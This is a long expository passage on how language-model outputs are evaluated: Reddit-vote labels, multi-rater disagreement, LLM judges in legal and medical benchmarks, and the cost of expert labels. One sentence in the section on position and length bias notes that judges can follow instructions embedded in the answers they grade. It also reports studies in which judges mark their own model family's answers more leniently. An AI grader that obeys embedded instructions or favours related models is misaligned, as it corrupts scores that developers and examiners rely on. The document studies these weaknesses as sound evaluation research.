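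0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.69

No model could do better without knowing something about the individual reader. If the researchers drop the 60 close pairs, the same model scores 90%, even though its ability to judge fiction hasn't changed and the readers are as divided as before.

### Reddit votes as labels

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used votes that a much larger group of readers had already cast for free. On r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum with almost 19 million subscribers, people post stories in response to a prompt and others vote for the ones they like. The researchers paired stories written for the same prompt and labelled the one with more votes as better. The test set has 2,480 pairs from 2023 onwards, and the training set has 43,827 earlier pairs.

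Raw vote counts would make poor labels, so the researchers filtered them:

- Each story needed at least 10 votes.
- The vote totals in a pair had to differ by at least 25%.
- The winner had to be the later of the two stories, because an earlier one has more time to collect votes.
- The winner had to be the shorter story about as often as the longer one. Before this step, the longer story won 65% of the time.

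These filters improved accuracy more than extra data did. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule levelled off at 65% accuracy. When trained on 1.03 million pairs that followed the timing rule but were not balanced for length, it reached 70%, and its scores were strongly biased toward longer stories. Both versions did worse than the same model trained on the 43,827 filtered pairs.

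The best reward models, including an ordinary one trained with the Bradley–Terry formula, agreed with the votes on 78% of the test pairs. The best LLM judge without this training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%. A generative reward model also reached 78% when it gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning, but only 72% with reasoning. This is the opposite of what Ying and colleagues would predict. The two datasets differ in language, genre and the source of their labels, so neither result settles whether reasoning helps.

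Fein and colleagues then tested their Bradley–Terry reward model on new stories. Two OpenAI models wrote dozens of stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. They showed these pairs to 46 crowd workers, with 10 to 13 reading each pair. Readers chose the story the reward model had picked as best 57% of the time and the one it had picked as worst 41% of the time.

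The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 78% measures agreement with the pooled votes of many people, while the 57% counts the choices of individual readers. Each reader who expressed a preference had about a 58% chance of choosing the favourite. If their choices were independent, a majority of 11 such readers would choose it about 71% of the time.

Still, 57% is a modest result for a comparison between the best and worst of dozens of stories. The reward model was trained on stories by people, and AI-written stories may differ in ways that were not in its training data. Crowd workers may want different things from a story than Reddit users do. Picking the highest-scoring story out of many also tends to favour stories that the reward model overrates, and this problem gets worse in reinforcement learning.

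### What a vote measures

A vote total depends on how many people saw a story as well as how many of them liked it. If 1,000 people read one story and 12% vote for it, while 200 read another and 40% vote for it, the first gets 120 votes and the second 80. The first is then labeled as better, even though its readers were much less likely to enjoy it. Reddit users can vote against a story they dislike, but most who are merely bored probably move on without voting. Early votes can also bring a story more readers and so more votes. The timing rule reduces the advantage of posting first but doesn't remove this effect.

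The forum's readers also have their own taste. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs themselves, they found that winning stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, while many losing ones felt dry or confusing. A lighthouse story with a comic twist might do better there than the one about the mother's handwriting. That preference wouldn't be a mistake, but the editors of a literary magazine could easily make the opposite choice.

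The researchers acknowledge that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and that people vote partly for social reasons, such as wanting to be kind to a writer. They describe their labels as the consensus preferences of these groups. A reward model trained on these labels is probably useful for predicting what this audience will enjoy, but its score is not a general measure of literary quality.

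### Twenty-five readers for each answer

Vote totals and majority labels hide how divided the readers were. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected enough opinions on each answer to show the divisions. They took 50 open-ended prompts that people had sent to a chatbot, such as requests for stories, slogans and ideas. For each prompt, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs of answers, for a total of 31,250 judgments.

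Readers often disagreed about which answer was better, and for some pairs the votes spread almost evenly over all the options. Three annotators, the number many datasets use, would usually still have produced a majority on such a pair, and a reward model would have learned from it that one answer was better.

Jiang and colleagues also compared the average human ratings with scores from language models, reward models and LLM judges. The scores correlated clearly less well with the ratings when answers were similar in quality or divided the readers. They conclude that current models represent a single consensus about quality and do not identify when several answers are equally good.

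Some of this drop is arithmetic. Suppose the average human ratings of a set of answers have a standard deviation of 1, and a reward model's score equals the human average plus a random error that also has a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is 0.71. If we keep only answers of similar quality, so that the human averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.45, although the reward model's errors are as large as before. The same thing can happen with divisive answers, because their averages often cluster near the middle of the scale. The lower correlations are therefore weak evidence that models judge these answers worse, but they show that a reward model's ranking is least reliable when the answers' average ratings are close.

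Training algorithms act on small differences in score, and Jiang and colleagues worry that a model will learn to favour one of several equally good answers. They also found that models already give very similar answers to open-ended prompts. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. The study doesn't establish whether reward models caused this similarity, and shared training data could also explain it.

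Even 25 opinions don't fully separate taste from error. If 13 readers prefer one story about the lighthouse keeper and 12 prefer another, they may have firm and opposite tastes, or they may hardly care and be choosing almost at random. Readers could mark each preference as strong or weak, which gives a clue. Strong preferences on both sides would point to a difference in taste, although some readers might still have missed a crucial line. If the preferences are weak, that would suggest most people find the stories about equally good. A developer who averages the votes would treat both cases as a tie. But if the preferences are strong, a model could please more readers by finding out which kind of story each of them wants.

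## When a language model does the grading

Collecting 25 opinions on every answer is practical for 50 prompts, but not for most evaluations. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 questions about American law, each with an average of 9.4 criteria written by attorneys. That makes 5,369 answers and about 50,000 verdicts. Three attorneys graded 341 criteria to test whether an LLM judge could do this work, and OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 then produced all the benchmark's scores. Using a judge saves attorneys' time, but it is only worthwhile if the verdicts are close to those attorneys would have given, and the usual measures of closeness are easy to misread.

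### One grading call

Suppose a developer wants to grade this reply to the patient who takes warfarin:

> Please avoid ibuprofen, because taking it with warfarin makes serious bleeding more likely. Paracetamol is usually a safer choice. Don't stop taking warfarin without talking to your doctor.

The developer's program sends the judge a single text containing the grading instructions, the patient's question, the reply and the rubric. The instructions specify an output format that another program can read. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) told each judge to act as a medical expert and gave it the same guidelines and worked examples they gave their physicians. Each judge could return only "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain" for each answer.

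With the invented rubric for the ibuprofen question, a judge might return this:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Passage quoted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about serious bleeding | +10 | met | "makes serious bleeding more likely" |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | +6 | met | "Paracetamol is usually a safer choice" |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +5 | not met | – |
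| Asks about past stomach ulcers | +3 | not met | – |
| Tells the patient to stop taking warfarin | −6 | met | "stop taking warfarin" |

A program then checks that each quoted passage appears in the reply. Nagl recommends this check and treats a failure as an error by the grading system, so the developer should run the judge again or ask a person, and never deduct points. The program also adds up the points, because language models make mistakes in sums. Here the total is 10 out of 24, or 0.42.

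The last verdict is wrong. The quote passes the check because the words "stop taking warfarin" are in the reply, but the full sentence tells the patient not to stop. The correct score is 16/24, or 0.67. A program can confirm that a passage exists, but someone has to read it to see whether the judge interpreted it correctly and whether it deserves the points. With the quote, a physician can find this mistake by reading one sentence. A wrong "not met" takes longer to catch because there is no passage to look up, so the physician has to reread the whole reply.

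### What the judge has to go on

A judge that sees only the question and the answer has to rely on its own knowledge. According to studies that Nagl reviews, such judges agree with experts only on questions the judges can answer correctly themselves. They are therefore least reliable on the hardest questions, where a developer most needs to know which answers are wrong.

Generic criteria don't supply the missing knowledge. In one legal study in the same review, the ratings of a judge that scored answers for "correctness" correlated with those of legal experts at 0.02 to 0.08. Generic criteria worked much better with a reference answer. On BenGER, a benchmark of German case solutions that Nagl helped create, a judge with ten general criteria and a reference solution had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of three human graders. But a reference answer shows only one way to solve the case,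 and the judge disagreed with people most about presentation and about solutions whose reasoning differed from the reference.

*GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested how different kinds of guidance affect grading by language models. In the study, 27 models graded 71 take-home solutions to a criminal case and 16 answers to a mock exam in public law, all written by German law students, on a scale from 0 to 18. Each model graded with minimal instructions, and then with fuller instructions plus a point scheme, a sample solution, or both. The researchers compared the models' grades with human grades using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts four times as much as a gap of two.

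| Model and exam | Minimal instructions | Point scheme | Sample solution | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, public law | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5, criminal law | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Mistral Large 3, public law | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Large 3, criminal law | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.1, public law | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.1, criminal law | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

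For GPT-5 and Mistral Large 3, the point scheme helped more than the sample solution, even though the solution contains more law. A plausible reason is that a solution shows what a perfect answer contains but not how many points to deduct for an omission. Some of the gain over minimal instructions may come from the fuller instructions, but the last two columns differ only in the point scheme, and adding it raised GPT-5's agreement from 0.79 to 0.91 in public law and from 0.39 to 0.60 in criminal law.

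GPT-5.1 did worse with each kind of guidance, and worst with both. Its results barely changed over three runs, so bad luck doesn't explain the decline. Newer models don't all have this problem, since GPT-5.2 went from 0.36 to 0.87 in public law. The cause is unknown. A law school that replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 and kept the same prompt would have seen agreement in public law fall from 0.91 to 0.36, so it makes sense to test each new model before using it.

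Nagl reports a similar benefit from rubrics when GPT-5 graded 205 scripts from four US law school exams. Its grades correlated with the professors' grades at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 without it.

GPT-5's public-law result of 0.91 equals the agreement between the course instructor and assistants who used his point scheme. But the figure is preliminary because it rests on only 16 scripts, all on one case. Agreement of 0.91 also allows for large errors. GPT-5 gave the instructor's exact grade to 29% of the scripts and came within one point on 67%, so it was at least two points off on a third. In criminal law it was at least two points off on 58%. The criminal-law solutions were more than four times as long, and a legal expert who hadn't set the assignment wrote the point scheme afterwards. There is no second set of human grades for these solutions,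 so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from GPT-5 and how much from inconsistent human grading.

### Judges and humans on the same scale

For Legal Research Bench, Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys and three candidate language-model judges grade the same 341 criteria on 45 answers. The judges' kappa with the attorneys' majority verdict was between 0.71 and 0.73, while the attorneys' kappa with each other was 0.64. A majority is easier to agree with than a single person, so the judges' higher kappa doesn't necessarily mean they graded better than the attorneys.

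To see why, suppose three attorneys and a judge are each right on 85% of criteria and make their errors independently. Two attorneys agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 0.75

The majority of the three is right about 94% of the time, because one attorney's slip is usually outvoted. The judge agrees with this majority more often:

0.85 × 0.94 + 0.15 × 0.06 ≈ 0.81

So the judge gets 81% and the attorneys 75%, even though all four are equally good.

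The attorneys' raw agreement makes a rough correction possible. Pairs of attorneys agreed on 83.4% of the criteria, according to the paper's table (the text describes the same figure as agreement with the majority). On each criterion, the three attorneys either all agreed or split two to one, and in a split only one of the three pairs agrees. If u is the share of unanimous verdicts:

u + (1 − u)/3 = 0.834, so u ≈ 0.75

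Each attorney is in the majority on all the unanimous criteria and, on average, on two thirds of the others, or about 92% overall. GPT-5.4 matched the majority on 87.4%. The attorneys did better by this measure, but it favours them because each attorney's own vote helps form the majority. The fairest comparison would be between GPT-5.4 and one attorney at a time, but the published totals only show that this agreement is between 79% and 87.5%. The attorneys agreed with one another 83.4% of the time, which is in the middle of that range, so the data don't show whether GPT-5.4 or the attorneys were more consistent with an individual attorney.

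Philipp and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each physician with the majority of the other nine. Their benchmark has 3,800 German exam questions with one missing term, such as the name of the hormone that lowers blood sugar, and each question has answers from five language models. All ten physicians graded the answers to 200 of the questions:

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two physicians with each other | 0.61 |
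| One physician with the majority of the other nine | 0.71 |
| Best judge (Gemini 3 Flash) with the majority of all ten | 0.69 |
| Second-best judge (GPT-5.4 Mini) with the majority of all ten | 0.62 |

The best judge looks clearly better than a physician when compared with the first row, but about as good or slightly worse when compared with the second. The other eight judges had kappas between 0.33 and 0.62, so only the best of them roughly match the first row, and all eight fall well short of the second. Even the best result may not carry over to replies like the one about ibuprofen, because the answers graded here were only a word or a short phrase and the graders could see a reference answer.

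*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a language model can replace a human grader, using a fairly small set of human labels. The test assumes that the same people labelled every item, which is often impractical with expensive experts. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this assumption. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and takes, for example, three human labels for each as one panel. It forms a second panel by replacing one of the three labels with the model's. The model passes if the labels in the mixed panel agree about as well as those in the all-human panel. Both panels have the same size and cover the same items, so differences in size or item difficulty don't affect the comparison. About 100 items are often enough, and models passed about half of the tests on real data.

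A pass means the model is about as good as one more grader of the same kind. The test is easier to pass if the human graders disagree a lot. Nagl notes that the judge for LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss law exams, passed the original test against three experts whose agreement was only 0.49. A judge could also pass by sharing the graders' mistakes, such as a preference for long memos.

### Lenient and strict judges

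Kappa gives equal weight to wrongly passing an answer and wrongly failing one. GPT-5.4 wrongly passed 5.6% of the 341 criteria and wrongly failed 7.0%. Because the attorneys failed only about a third of the criteria, GPT-5.4 passed about 17% of those they failed and failed about 10% of those they passed. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, these last two rates were 9% and 14%.

Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 because its two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, so its overall pass rate (66.3%) was close to the attorneys' (67.7%). This is a good reason for estimating how often models succeed. A law firm that wants to know which answers it can rely on would probably prefer Gemini, which let through about half as many failures as GPT-5.4.

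Small error rates matter more when a score depends on every criterion. In Legal Research Bench, an answer counts as correct only if it meets all the criteria and its citations check out. If GPT-5.4, as the judge, wrongly marked each satisfied criterion as failed 10% of the time, independently, a perfect answer with eight criteria would pass only about 43% of the time. But it agreed with the attorneys' majority on 86.7% of whole answers, so its errors probably cluster in a few difficult ones. Pairs of attorneys agreed with each other slightly more often, on 87.9%, even though it is easier to agree with a majority than with a single attorney.

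### Failing answers and minority readings

Good average agreement can hide serious errors on the answers that matter most. For example, the LLM judge in the Polish study gave high marks to all three draft judgments that the examining committee had failed. The problem might never have shown up in a set of ordinary exam scripts, with few such cases. Nagl also points out that a judge can correlate perfectly with an examiner while giving every script three points too many, which would leave the ranking unchanged but pass some students who should fail.

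In the study of Thai bar examiners, also in Nagl's review, 26 LLM judges graded the essays too. Where the grading regulation gave no answer and the examiners disagreed, 22 of the LLM judges gave scores in or near the range that fitted the majority's reading. None reproduced the minority's reading, although it was defensible. A panel of several LLM judges would not have helped, because they would mostly have agreed with each other and made the question look settled.

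Validating a language-model judge against majority labels penalizes it for siding with a thoughtful minority. Nagl suggests accepting any of several grades as correct when experts can defend more than one. He cites research in which judges chosen for their agreement with a single forced label performed up to 31% worse.

Physicians sometimes abstain from grading an answer, but model judges rarely do. Philipp and colleagues let graders abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, and the median physician did so for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. The two best model judges never abstained, so a developer could not have used their abstentions to decide which answers to send to a physician.

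### Judges grading their own relatives

Five of the judges in the German study also graded their own answers. Four of them marked those answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. The fifth marked its own correct about 4 points less often.

Philipp and colleagues interpret this as bias, but their comparison doesn't control for general leniency. A judge that marks every answer too generously would do the same to its own. A model could also overrate its own answers without favouring them. If it has learned incorrectly that a drug causes a certain side effect, it may give that answer in the exam and then mark it correct. Either way, the model's score comes out too high, so it is safer to use a judge from a different family.

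Drozdov and colleagues found that each judge agreed with the attorneys least on answers by models from its own company. They conclude that the judges were not lenient toward related models, but this is weak evidence, since a judge that was too lenient with those answers would also disagree with the attorneys about them.

### Position, length and repeated runs

A judge that compares two answers can show position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because it comes first or because it comes second. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias by showing judges each pair of texts in both orders. For creative writing, the share of pairs with contradictory verdicts ranged from 10.6% for Kimi K2.6 to 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini. For medical reviews, it ranged from 21% to 56%.

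Researchers can cancel out this bias by having the model judge each pair in both orders and averaging the results, which doubles the number of judgments. But a consistent judge can still be inaccurate. Kimi K2.6 was the most consistent judge of creative writing, yet it chose the text that human annotators preferred only 56% of the time.

Length is harder to correct because longer answers often contain more. In Legal Research Bench, models that wrote longer answers tended to meet all the criteria more often, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 across the 13 models. The attorneys' own reference answers averaged 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320. Drozdov and colleagues think length mostly reflects ability, and point out that GPT-5.5 came second with about 990 words. But longer answers also have more chances to include each point on a checklist, and the benchmark doesn't penalize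 irrelevant material. An experiment that padded the same answers without adding any law would help separate these explanations.

Judges can also follow instructions that a writer has embedded in the answer they are grading.

The same judge may grade the same answer differently on another run, even with identical instructions. Al Zubaer and colleagues ran every grading three times. In public law, GPT-5's agreement had a standard deviation of 0.02 when it was given the point scheme and sample solution. DeepSeek V3.1's agreement, with the point scheme alone, averaged 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.19. With 16 scripts, a few changed grades are enough to cause such swings.

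Combining several judges sometimes helps, but it can only remove errors that the judges don't share. In public law, the median grade of three large open models had a kappa of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the best of the three. In the German clinical study, a majority vote of five judges gained almost nothing over the best one (0.695 versus 0.694), even though Philipp and colleagues chose the best combination using the same questions they tested it on.

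A company may also update the judge without changing its name. In one study that Nagl cites, model updates changed a judge's severity by as much as 133 points out of 1,000. The developer then can't compare scores from before and after an update without regrading the old answers.

### Very long answers

Most tests of LLM judges use answers of a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words). For their benchmark LongJudgeBench, Chen and colleagues used texts averaging about 9,250 tokens, including research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing and medical reviews. They tested eight judges, counting one model twice because they ran it with and without extended reasoning. They tested each judge with no guide and, where possible, also with a rubric, a reference or both.

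The best combination matched the human experts' judgments 67% of the time, and the average was 56%. Chen and colleagues compare these figures with 50% for random guessing on pairs. A judge can score below 50% without being worse than random, because many of the tasks ask for separate scores, and a judge that gives two texts the same score is marked wrong if the experts preferred one of them. The researchers also marked a judge wrong when the text was too long for it to read or when it refused to grade, as happened with some questions on criminal law.

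Guidance helped on some tasks but not others. Rubrics raised accuracy on one set of research reports from 55% to 71%. References raised accuracy from 55% to 82% on a task that mostly involved checking whether a final answer was correct. On creative writing, the eight judges averaged about 58% with or without a rubric. Rubrics slightly lowered accuracy on the medical reviews, where judges had to assess how insightful the analysis was.

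Judges became less accurate on longer texts in three of the six datasets but not in the others, and some did better on longer creative writing, so length alone doesn't explain the poor results. The individual failures suggest that judges often reward coverage over substance. In one case, a user wanted to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation was uncertain. The answer had about 12,000 tokens on the software and related topics but only a few sentences on the orientation problem. The judge gave it 9.26, and the human score was 5.87. In another case, the judge confused two web technologies with similar names and gave 8.85 to an answer about the wrong one. The human score was 5.37.

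This affects legal memos too. A long, orderly survey of the law can make it easy to miss that the client was laid off. An instance-specific criterion about the layoff would direct the grading model to the right paragraph, but only if a lawyer had thought to write one.

### Suitable uses

The evidence is strongest for comparing models, because random errors in single verdicts largely cancel out over thousands of answers. Systematic errors, such as leniency toward one family of models, remain. Nagl considers a judge with an expert-written rubric, validated against legal experts, the best-supported design for legal benchmarks. This design is still too imprecise to rank closely matched models. Only two of the 12 pairs of adjacent models in Legal Research Bench's ranking differed by more than chance would easily explain.

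Feedback on practice exams is also a reasonable use, since a student can ignore a bad comment or take it to a tutor. Al Zubaer and colleagues recommend their graders only for low-stakes uses like this. But no one has yet shown that feedback from a model improves law students' learning. A student whose practice grades are too generous may also not find that out until the real exam.

The case for grading with a language model is much weaker for fiction. A model can check whether a story about a lighthouse keeps to the prompt, but its 58% accuracy in comparing pairs of texts is too low for it to replace human readers.

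In exams for credit and in clinical evaluation, the evidence supports using a language model only as an assistant, perhaps as a second reader that flags scripts for the examiner to check again. When researchers reviewed the largest disagreements on the American law exams, they found mistakes by both the professor and the model. The time saved may be modest, since in one calculus exam people had to grade about 70% of the items before the results were as accurate as human grading. Graders also tend to move toward a grade they have already seen, so Nagl advises examiners to form their own view of a script before looking at the model's grade.

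## Why expert labels are few, costly and noisy

When a language model does the grading, an examiner still has to write the rubric, and someone has to check the model's grades against those of other experts. AI researchers call all such contributions labels, including the answer key to an arithmetic problem, a physician's judgment of a reply, and an editor's choice between two stories. Some labels are far cheaper than others, mainly because people in some fields have already produced and published them for other reasons.

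### What one more label costs

A program can invent multiplication problems and answer them. For harder mathematics, developers mostly reuse problems that teachers and competition organisers wrote long ago. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traced 1.45 million problems in public training sets back to 20 sources. Chinese school exercises and olympiad problems account for 44% of the problems. Someone once paid for these answers, but developers can now copy them for almost nothing, and a program can use each one to grade any number of attempts.

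Existing answer keys contain mistakes. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on training a model for science and mathematics, describes how its developers found wrong answers in their own data. One language model solved each question, and another compared the result with the key. About 80% of the keys matched on the first attempt, and further attempts raised the total to about 92%. A key that never matches may be wrong, or the question may be too hard for the model. Repeated attempts also give a wrong key more chances to match by accident. Despite these limits, the procedure can flag possible errors using computing time rather than an expert's time.

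Programmers publish much of their work on GitHub, including the tests they write to confirm that a repair works. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) turned this record into training tasks. They started with about 580,000 candidate repairs, and an AI agent worked out how to install and test each project. Their software then ran the tests before and after the programmer's repair, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing, with identical results in three runs. Three language models also had to agree that the written description of the problem was clear enough. This left 32,079 tasks, about one in eighteen. Nobody checked them individually, but the researchers flag tasks whose tests look too restrictive. *MEnvAgent* (2026), which uses a similar method, reports that building a test environment costs 0.09 to 0.48, apparently in US dollars,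 in five common programming languages.

Expert-written rubrics cost far more. To build LexRubric, Chen and colleagues paid each expert $44.10 to $73.50 per question for a reference answer and a rubric, and three experts worked on every question. The 872 questions cost about $154,000 in total, or $177 each. At least a quarter were later discarded, so each of the 649 questions in the final benchmark cost about $237.

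Experts who graded answers with finished rubrics for LexRubric received about $1.50 per question, which apparently covered the answers of six models. Writing a rubric therefore cost about 30 to 50 times as much per expert as applying it. This is a good reason for developers to have experts write the criteria and leave most of the grading to a language model.

Price alone is a poor guide to how much work experts did. Shi and colleagues report that each item in PLawBench took about three expert hours and cost more than 100 yuan (roughly $14). If an item is a question with its rubric, the whole benchmark took around 2,550 hours, and each question cost less than a tenth as much as one in LexRubric. The difference probably reflects pay more than difficulty, and the experts may have received other compensation besides the fee.

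The same problem affects JudgmentBench, for which attorneys spent 242 hours grading and comparing answers. Many of them worked for free, so Yang and colleagues imputed a value of $48,500 to this time. They valued an hour from a large law firm at $1,000 and an hour from a lawyer recruited by Snorkel AI at $125. These rates imply that the law firms contributed only about 21 hours but 43% of the total value. Scoring one answer with a rubric took a median of 4.73 minutes, which would cost about $10 at the lower rate and $79 at the higher one.

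### The size of the published sets

The table compares sets that have checkable answers with sets that experts labelled. A dash means there is no figure for agreement between graders.

| Source | Field | Size | Who or what supplied the labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Mathematics | 13 overlapping sets of 17,000 to 481,000 problems | Answer keys | – |
| Badertdinov and colleagues | Code | 32,079 tasks, plus over 120,000 without ready-made environments | Programmers' tests | Same result in three runs |
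| Borgohain and Mariathas | Medicine (HealthBench) | 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases | 186 physicians | κ about 0.38 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Medicine (ClinConsensus) | 2,500 cases | 141 physicians | Macro-F1 0.77 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Finance and law (PRBench) | 1,100 tasks | 182 professionals | κ 0.59 |
| Shi and colleagues | Law (PLawBench) | 850 questions | 39 legal experts | – |
| Chen and colleagues | Law (LexRubric) | 649 questions | Three legal experts per question | κ 0.59, expert with LLM judge |
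| Yang and colleagues | Law (JudgmentBench) | 3,069 judgments on 30 tasks | 51 attorneys | 66% with the majority choice of the other attorneys |
| *Beyond Correctness* | Creative writing | 1,800 pairs of texts | 11 trained annotators | At least two of three, by design |

*Rewarding Creativity* (2026) adds 500 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters compared, with written reasons for each choice.

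Dataset sizes are hard to compare because the units differ. The known answer to a mathematics problem can be used to grade any model's attempt at it, and so can a legal rubric for its question, if a person or a language model applies it. But a physician's verdict covers only one criterion for one reply, and a preference covers only one pair of texts. HealthBench's 60,896 verdicts cover just 34 criteria, so their number can't be compared directly with PLawBench's 850 questions.

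The mathematics figures also overstate the supply. Developers often build a new set by filtering or rewriting older ones, so adding up the 13 sizes would count many problems several times. About 31% of the 1.45 million problems that Huang and colleagues traced are computer-generated. They also found 36,148 items that closely match questions in common mathematics tests, and developers should remove these items before using those tests. Even so, there are hundreds of times more checkable problems than legal questions with expert rubrics.

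### Grading one training run by hand

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on 20,000 legal prompts, with 16 answers to each, and have attorneys grade every answer. One pass through the prompts produces 320,000 answers. At 4.73 minutes per answer:

320,000 × 4.73 / 60 ≈ 25,000 hours

The work would take one attorney nearly 13 years at 2,000 hours a year. It would cost about $3.2 million at $125 an hour, or $25 million at $1,000 an hour.

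A large company could perhaps afford this, but the delay would be harder to accept. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, a model answered 128 mathematics problems eight times each at every training step, and a program scored all 1,024 answers before the model's weights changed. Grading 1,024 legal answers instead would take about 81 attorney hours per step. A hundred attorneys working at once would need 48 minutes for each step, so a full run of 500 steps would take them ten 40-hour weeks.

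The developer also could not reuse the grades for another pass, because by then the model would be writing different answers. Rubrics can be reused on new answers. Writing 20,000 rubrics at three hours each would take 60,000 hours, more than twice as long as grading one pass, but if a language model applied them, the developer would have saved expert time by the third pass. This saving depends on the language model applying the rubrics accurately enough.

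### How noise multiplies the cost

The 25,000 hours pay for one opinion on each answer. To make the grades more reliable, the developer can average the opinions of several graders. The Spearman–Brown formula, which linked one law professor's reliability to that of a panel of 17, can be rearranged to give the number of graders k that raises a single grader's reliability r to a target R:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

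If r is 0.58, as it was for the professors in 1968, and the target is 0.90, k is 6.5, so the developer needs seven graders. The next table gives the number of graders for other cases, rounded up. For physicians, it uses HealthBench's kappa of about 0.38 as a rough substitute for reliability.

| Grader | Reliability of one | Graders for 0.80 | Graders for 0.90 | Graders for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
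| Law professor grading essays | 0.58 | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| Physician judging one criterion | 0.38 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| Poet rating haiku | 0.33 | 9 | 19 | 39 |

With seven graders per answer, one training pass would need about 177,000 hours. This is only an illustration, because the professors had no scoring guide and attorneys with a good rubric might be more consistent. The benefit of adding graders also shrinks quickly. Adding the seventh raises reliability only from 0.89 to 0.91, about a tenth of the improvement from adding the second.

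A developer would save money by buying extra opinions only for cases where experts are likely to disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict these cases in HealthBench, with little success. They measured how often a disputed case received a higher predicted risk of disagreement than an undisputed one, so guessing would score 0.50. A model based on simple features, such as the length of the reply, scored 0.58. Models based on a numerical representation of the full text scored about 0.48.

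Evaluators can ask a third physician only when the first two disagree. At HealthBench's rate of disagreement, this would take about 2.2 verdicts per case instead of three. A majority would settle the disputed cases, but this method would miss cases where the first two physicians made the same mistake.

Matching cases to specialists may not reduce noise. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less within their own specialty, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person graded, so they could easily have missed a real effect. They also compared disagreement across 26 specialties and found no pair that clearly differed. Cardiologists may still catch errors about the heart that other physicians miss, even if they disagree with each other just as often.

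### Why professional work yields few labels

The cheapest labels are by-products of ordinary work, such as a partner's corrections to a junior lawyer's memo or a consultant's changes to a treatment plan. Unlike many programmers, lawyers and physicians don't publish their drafts and corrections. Professional secrecy and patient confidentiality keep most of these files private, and removing names may not be enough when the facts of a case identify the people in it.

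Exam scripts could be another source of expert labels because they come with grades, but Nagl explains that under EU law both a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments are personal data. A university needs a legal basis and a contract before sending them to a company that runs a language model, even if it replaces names with codes.

Legal AI companies often ask lawyers to invent realistic tasks instead. Former attorneys at large firms wrote the hypothetical tasks in Harvey's BigLaw Bench. Harvey still kept the tasks private until it let Yang and colleagues publish 30 of the 100. According to Yang and colleagues, most other benchmarks in which experts assess professional legal work also come from companies and are not fully public.

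Expert labels can be scarce even when confidentiality isn't the obstacle. Chen and colleagues had more than 50,000 real questions from people seeking legal help, but selected only 622 for annotation. They filtered out many because of problems such as vague wording or low practical value, but expert time was probably a major limit too. At $177 per question, annotating all 50,000 would have cost almost $9 million.

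#### Results that come late

Outcomes such as a patient's recovery or a court's ruling on an argument often take months and depend on much besides the quality of the advice, which limits their use as free labels. For this reason, Yang and colleagues reject a test in which attorneys would judge which of two briefs came from the winning side.

Court outcomes carry some information about the quality of legal briefs, but they are very noisy labels. Suppose the better of two briefs wins 55% of the time because other factors decide most cases. A researcher would need about 800 pairs of briefs to have an 80% chance of showing that the better brief wins more than half the time. By contrast, a developer can test a software repair within minutes, get a much clearer result, and run the test again.

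#### Preferences that expire

A preference label covers only the two answers compared. If an attorney prefers memo A to memo B, nobody can tell from her choice alone how good memo C is. A reward model can estimate that, but its predictions become less reliable the more an answer differs from those in its training data.

Old comparisons also become less useful as models improve. Knowing which of two clumsy stories from 2023 an expert preferred is little help in judging two polished ones. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, asked experts to compare only the two best reports that their systems produced for each question, because a model learns little from easy choices. As the systems improve, experts will probably need to compare new pairs, whereas the answer to an arithmetic problem never needs updating.

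#### Standards that move

Rubrics last longer than preferences, but medical and legal ones can also go out of date. When a new guideline comes out, a criterion that used to reward good replies may start to reward bad ones. The memo on the two-year non-compete clause needs different criteria in California, where such clauses are generally void, than in a state that enforces them. For fiction, labels from Reddit readers can't replace labels from literary editors. Each change of place or audience therefore leaves a developer with fewer usable labels, even if the total stays the same.

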